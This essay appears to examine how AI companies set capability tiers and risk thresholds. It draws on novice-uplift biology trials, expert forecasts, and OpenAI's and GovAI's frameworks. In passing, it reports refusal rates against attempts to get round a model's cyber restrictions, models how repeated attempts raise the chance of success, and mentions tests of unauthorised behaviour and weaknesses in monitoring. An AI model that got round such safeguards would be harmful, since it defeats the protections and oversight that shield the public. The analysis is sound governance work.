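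The trial doesn't show that the precautionary ratings were wrong. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns people with basic technical training, while most of these participants were undergraduates with no more than two weeks of relevant practice. A company that gives a rating because it can't rule out danger also isn't predicting that an average novice will succeed. If failing to protect against a dangerous model would be 50 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

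But the trial weakens the case for inferring risk from test scores. With the safety filters off, it measured something close to inherent risk, and the advantage was still much smaller than the models' exam results might suggest.

### Newer evidence on novices

By contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had answered. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so what a model can do differs from what it enables a person to do.

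In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only thing holding the novices back, and that a repeat of the trial with 2026 models could find a larger effect. Nobody appears to have published one.

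The laboratory work ended in August 2025, and companies had released newer models by the time the results came out the following February. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for a new trial about every six months. It also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and says it isn't yet clear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

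### Why companies rate capability first

The companies accused of this confusion reply that a tier should leave out safeguards because it is used to choose them. A fuel tanker carries the same flammable label however carefully it is driven. People use the label to see which precautions the cargo needs, and inspectors check separately whether the driver has taken them.

OpenAI rates a model's capability and then judges the residual risk. For a Critical model, it also has to judge the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

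If the rating accounted for safeguards, it would fall as soon as a company installed them, and staff might then conclude that the model no longer needed them. The low rating would also understate the risk if someone stole the model and removed its protections. OpenAI's 2023 system had a second rating that accounted for safeguards, and the company abandoned it.

Estimating the likelihood of a rare catastrophe directly is also much harder than testing a capability. Hazard B, the one-in-a-thousand disaster, would probably not appear in a century of records, and AI companies have only a few years of experience with models that change every few months.

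This is a good defence of the order of the steps, but it makes the later judgment about residual risk very important, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment. For example, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement. But if an attacker could make ten independent attempts, each with the remaining 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is:

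1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 59%

The real figure could be much lower, since OpenAI chose difficult requests for the test and adds filters and monitoring to the model's own refusals. It could also be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards together were sufficient, but it did not publish a maximum acceptable risk that readers could compare with the result.

### Setting a limit on risk

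Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose that companies start from such a maximum. They call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, because harm also depends on how many malicious people there are, how capable they are and how well society can defend itself. A risk threshold would limit the harm itself. For example, a company could decide that a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

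They would use the limit mainly to set capability thresholds, in three steps:

1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the ways a capability could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and require safeguards there.

In their example, the capability is giving instructions for obtaining biological weapons, and the harms include deaths and economic damage. A company can use the risk model to help find how good the instructions can get before the risk of those harms exceeds the company's limit.

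Suppose, for example, that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about 1 in 1,000. A company decides that its model may add at most another 1 in 1,000 to that chance. Without safeguards, the model would reach this limit by doubling each attacker's chance of success, so the company sets its capability threshold there.

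The table shows how much the model would add to the chance per 1,000 years. The three multipliers are illustrative and come from the novice studies, neither of which measured attacks.

| The model multiplies success by | 100 attackers, no safeguards | 100 attackers, safeguards stop 90% | 1,000 attackers, safeguards stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| 2.62 | 1.62 | 0.16 | 1.62 |
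| 4.16 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 3.16 |

Without safeguards, the model is within the limit at the laboratory trial's central estimate and over it at the top of the plausible range. Safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten bring every row within the limit, but that benefit disappears if there are ten times as many attackers as the company assumed. A capability test can help estimate the multiplier in the first column, but it doesn't measure the number of attackers.

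Considering how likely harm is could loosen thresholds as well as tighten them. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and gave little weight to how likely that was. This can make thresholds too strict if, for example, few malicious people would ever get access to the model. Google DeepMind has since included expected harm in some of its definitions.

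A common limit on expected deaths would also make tiers comparable across hazards. OpenAI uses "High" for both biology and cybersecurity, but nobody has shown that the two thresholds carry the same risk. If a company set both thresholds by the same limit, it could divide its safety budget more consistently.

The limits would have to account for how many hazards they cover. American regulators once set three separate limits of 30 in a million for different dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A company that allowed itself an added risk of 1 in 1,000 in each of three categories would accept about 3 in 1,000 overall.

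### How much risk is acceptable

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades, but those limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. British rules for transporting dangerous substances treat a chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, while Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels set that limit at 1 in a billion. Hazard B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, which would be ten times the British limit and a million times the Swiss one.

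Many industries use two risk limits. An activity above the upper limit is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. AI developers could use the same structure, but they would first have to decide how to weigh deaths against benefits such as new medicines. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make that decision.

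### Attempts to put numbers on the risk

Some researchers have tried to estimate parts of a risk model by asking experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted the results of the novice trial and then said how the actual results changed their views of the biological risk.

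According to Hong and colleagues, experts and superforecasters expected 12.0% of the internet-only group and 27.0% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but 6.6% and 5.2% did. The forecasts were about twice too high for people without AI and five times too high for people with it. Few participants succeeded, so the actual rates are uncertain, but the forecasters were predicting a controlled experiment that lasted only eight weeks. Forecasts of how many terrorists will use a future model, and how many will succeed, are based on far less evidence.

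Another method splits an attack into stages and asks different people to estimate how much a model helps with each. Koessler and colleagues recommend this partly because assessors who see only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. But errors in the same direction multiply. If an attack has five stages and every assessor underestimates the chance of success at their stage by 20%, the combined estimate is 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the true figure.

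Anthropic also quantifies risk in its Risk Reports, but a company that estimates the risk of its own product has an interest in a low figure. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". Independent assessors could reduce this problem, but much of the evidence they need is confidential, including companies' data on how people use their models and governments' intelligence about potential attackers.

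Capability tiers can also create unwarranted confidence. When a company says a model is below a threshold, people may assume its risk is acceptable, but Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether companies' thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help set their thresholds, but rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions until the estimates improve. This seems right for now, since even a rough estimate can reveal that a threshold depends on an implausible assumption about the number of attackers.

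### Whether one level is enough inside a company

A single level is defensible if its users choose from the same list of actions and the best action changes at each boundary. If the level leaves out something important, the missing quantity should also change with the level, be impossible to measure in time, or be available alongside it.

OpenAI's staff share a list of what each cybersecurity tier requires. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. The dispute over High cyber capability and long-range autonomy shows that people can disagree about what is on the list, but clearer wording could fix this without changing the scale.

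The best action also changes at the boundaries. As soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level, it isolated testing environments and restricted network access. But it had no higher boundary for later models. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber share the top level, as Fukushima and Chernobyl do on the nuclear scale, so decisions about who can use each model have to depend on something else.

The quantities a capability tier leaves out don't reliably rise or fall with it. Companies add safeguards as capability rises, so a more capable model can have less residual risk than a weaker one. In OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved better than Sol.

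But staff have to act before anyone can measure the risk. Safeguards take time to build, and the novice trial took about eight months from its first session to publication. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also sees evidence about safeguards alongside the rating. A capability tier is therefore a reasonable way to trigger precautions inside a company, as long as nobody treats it as the final decision on release.

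### Whether one level is enough in public

People outside the company have different decisions to make. A hospital's security manager wants to know whether attackers can now use the model and how soon to fix the hospital's software. A regulator needs evidence that the safeguards work, and a customer may want to know which tasks the model will refuse. None of them can work out what to do from the label "Critical", and a move from High to Critical changes their best action only if it also changes what attackers can access.

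The security manager could easily conclude, wrongly, from GPT-6 Cyber's rating that the model is an immediate danger, although OpenAI released it only to vetted customers. Its use may even have made some software safer, because CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. A model rated only High could be more dangerous if its developer released the weights, since anyone could then remove its refusals.

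The missing information is often available, but not where most people will see it. OpenAI published Astra's refusal rates, its test results for unauthorised behaviour and its weaknesses in monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that Astra can find and exploit new flaws "with the right tools and access". A reader who sees only "critical" in a headline misses that condition, much as someone who sees only an amber warning misses the ticked cell in the Met Office's matrix.

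Companies could briefly state beside each tier whether they have confirmed the capability or merely can't rule it out, who can use the model, and what independent testers found about its safeguards. For GPT-6 Cyber, the first two entries would be "confirmed" and "vetted customers only". This still wouldn't be an estimate of risk, but a security manager could tell from it that the model was not yet available to the public.
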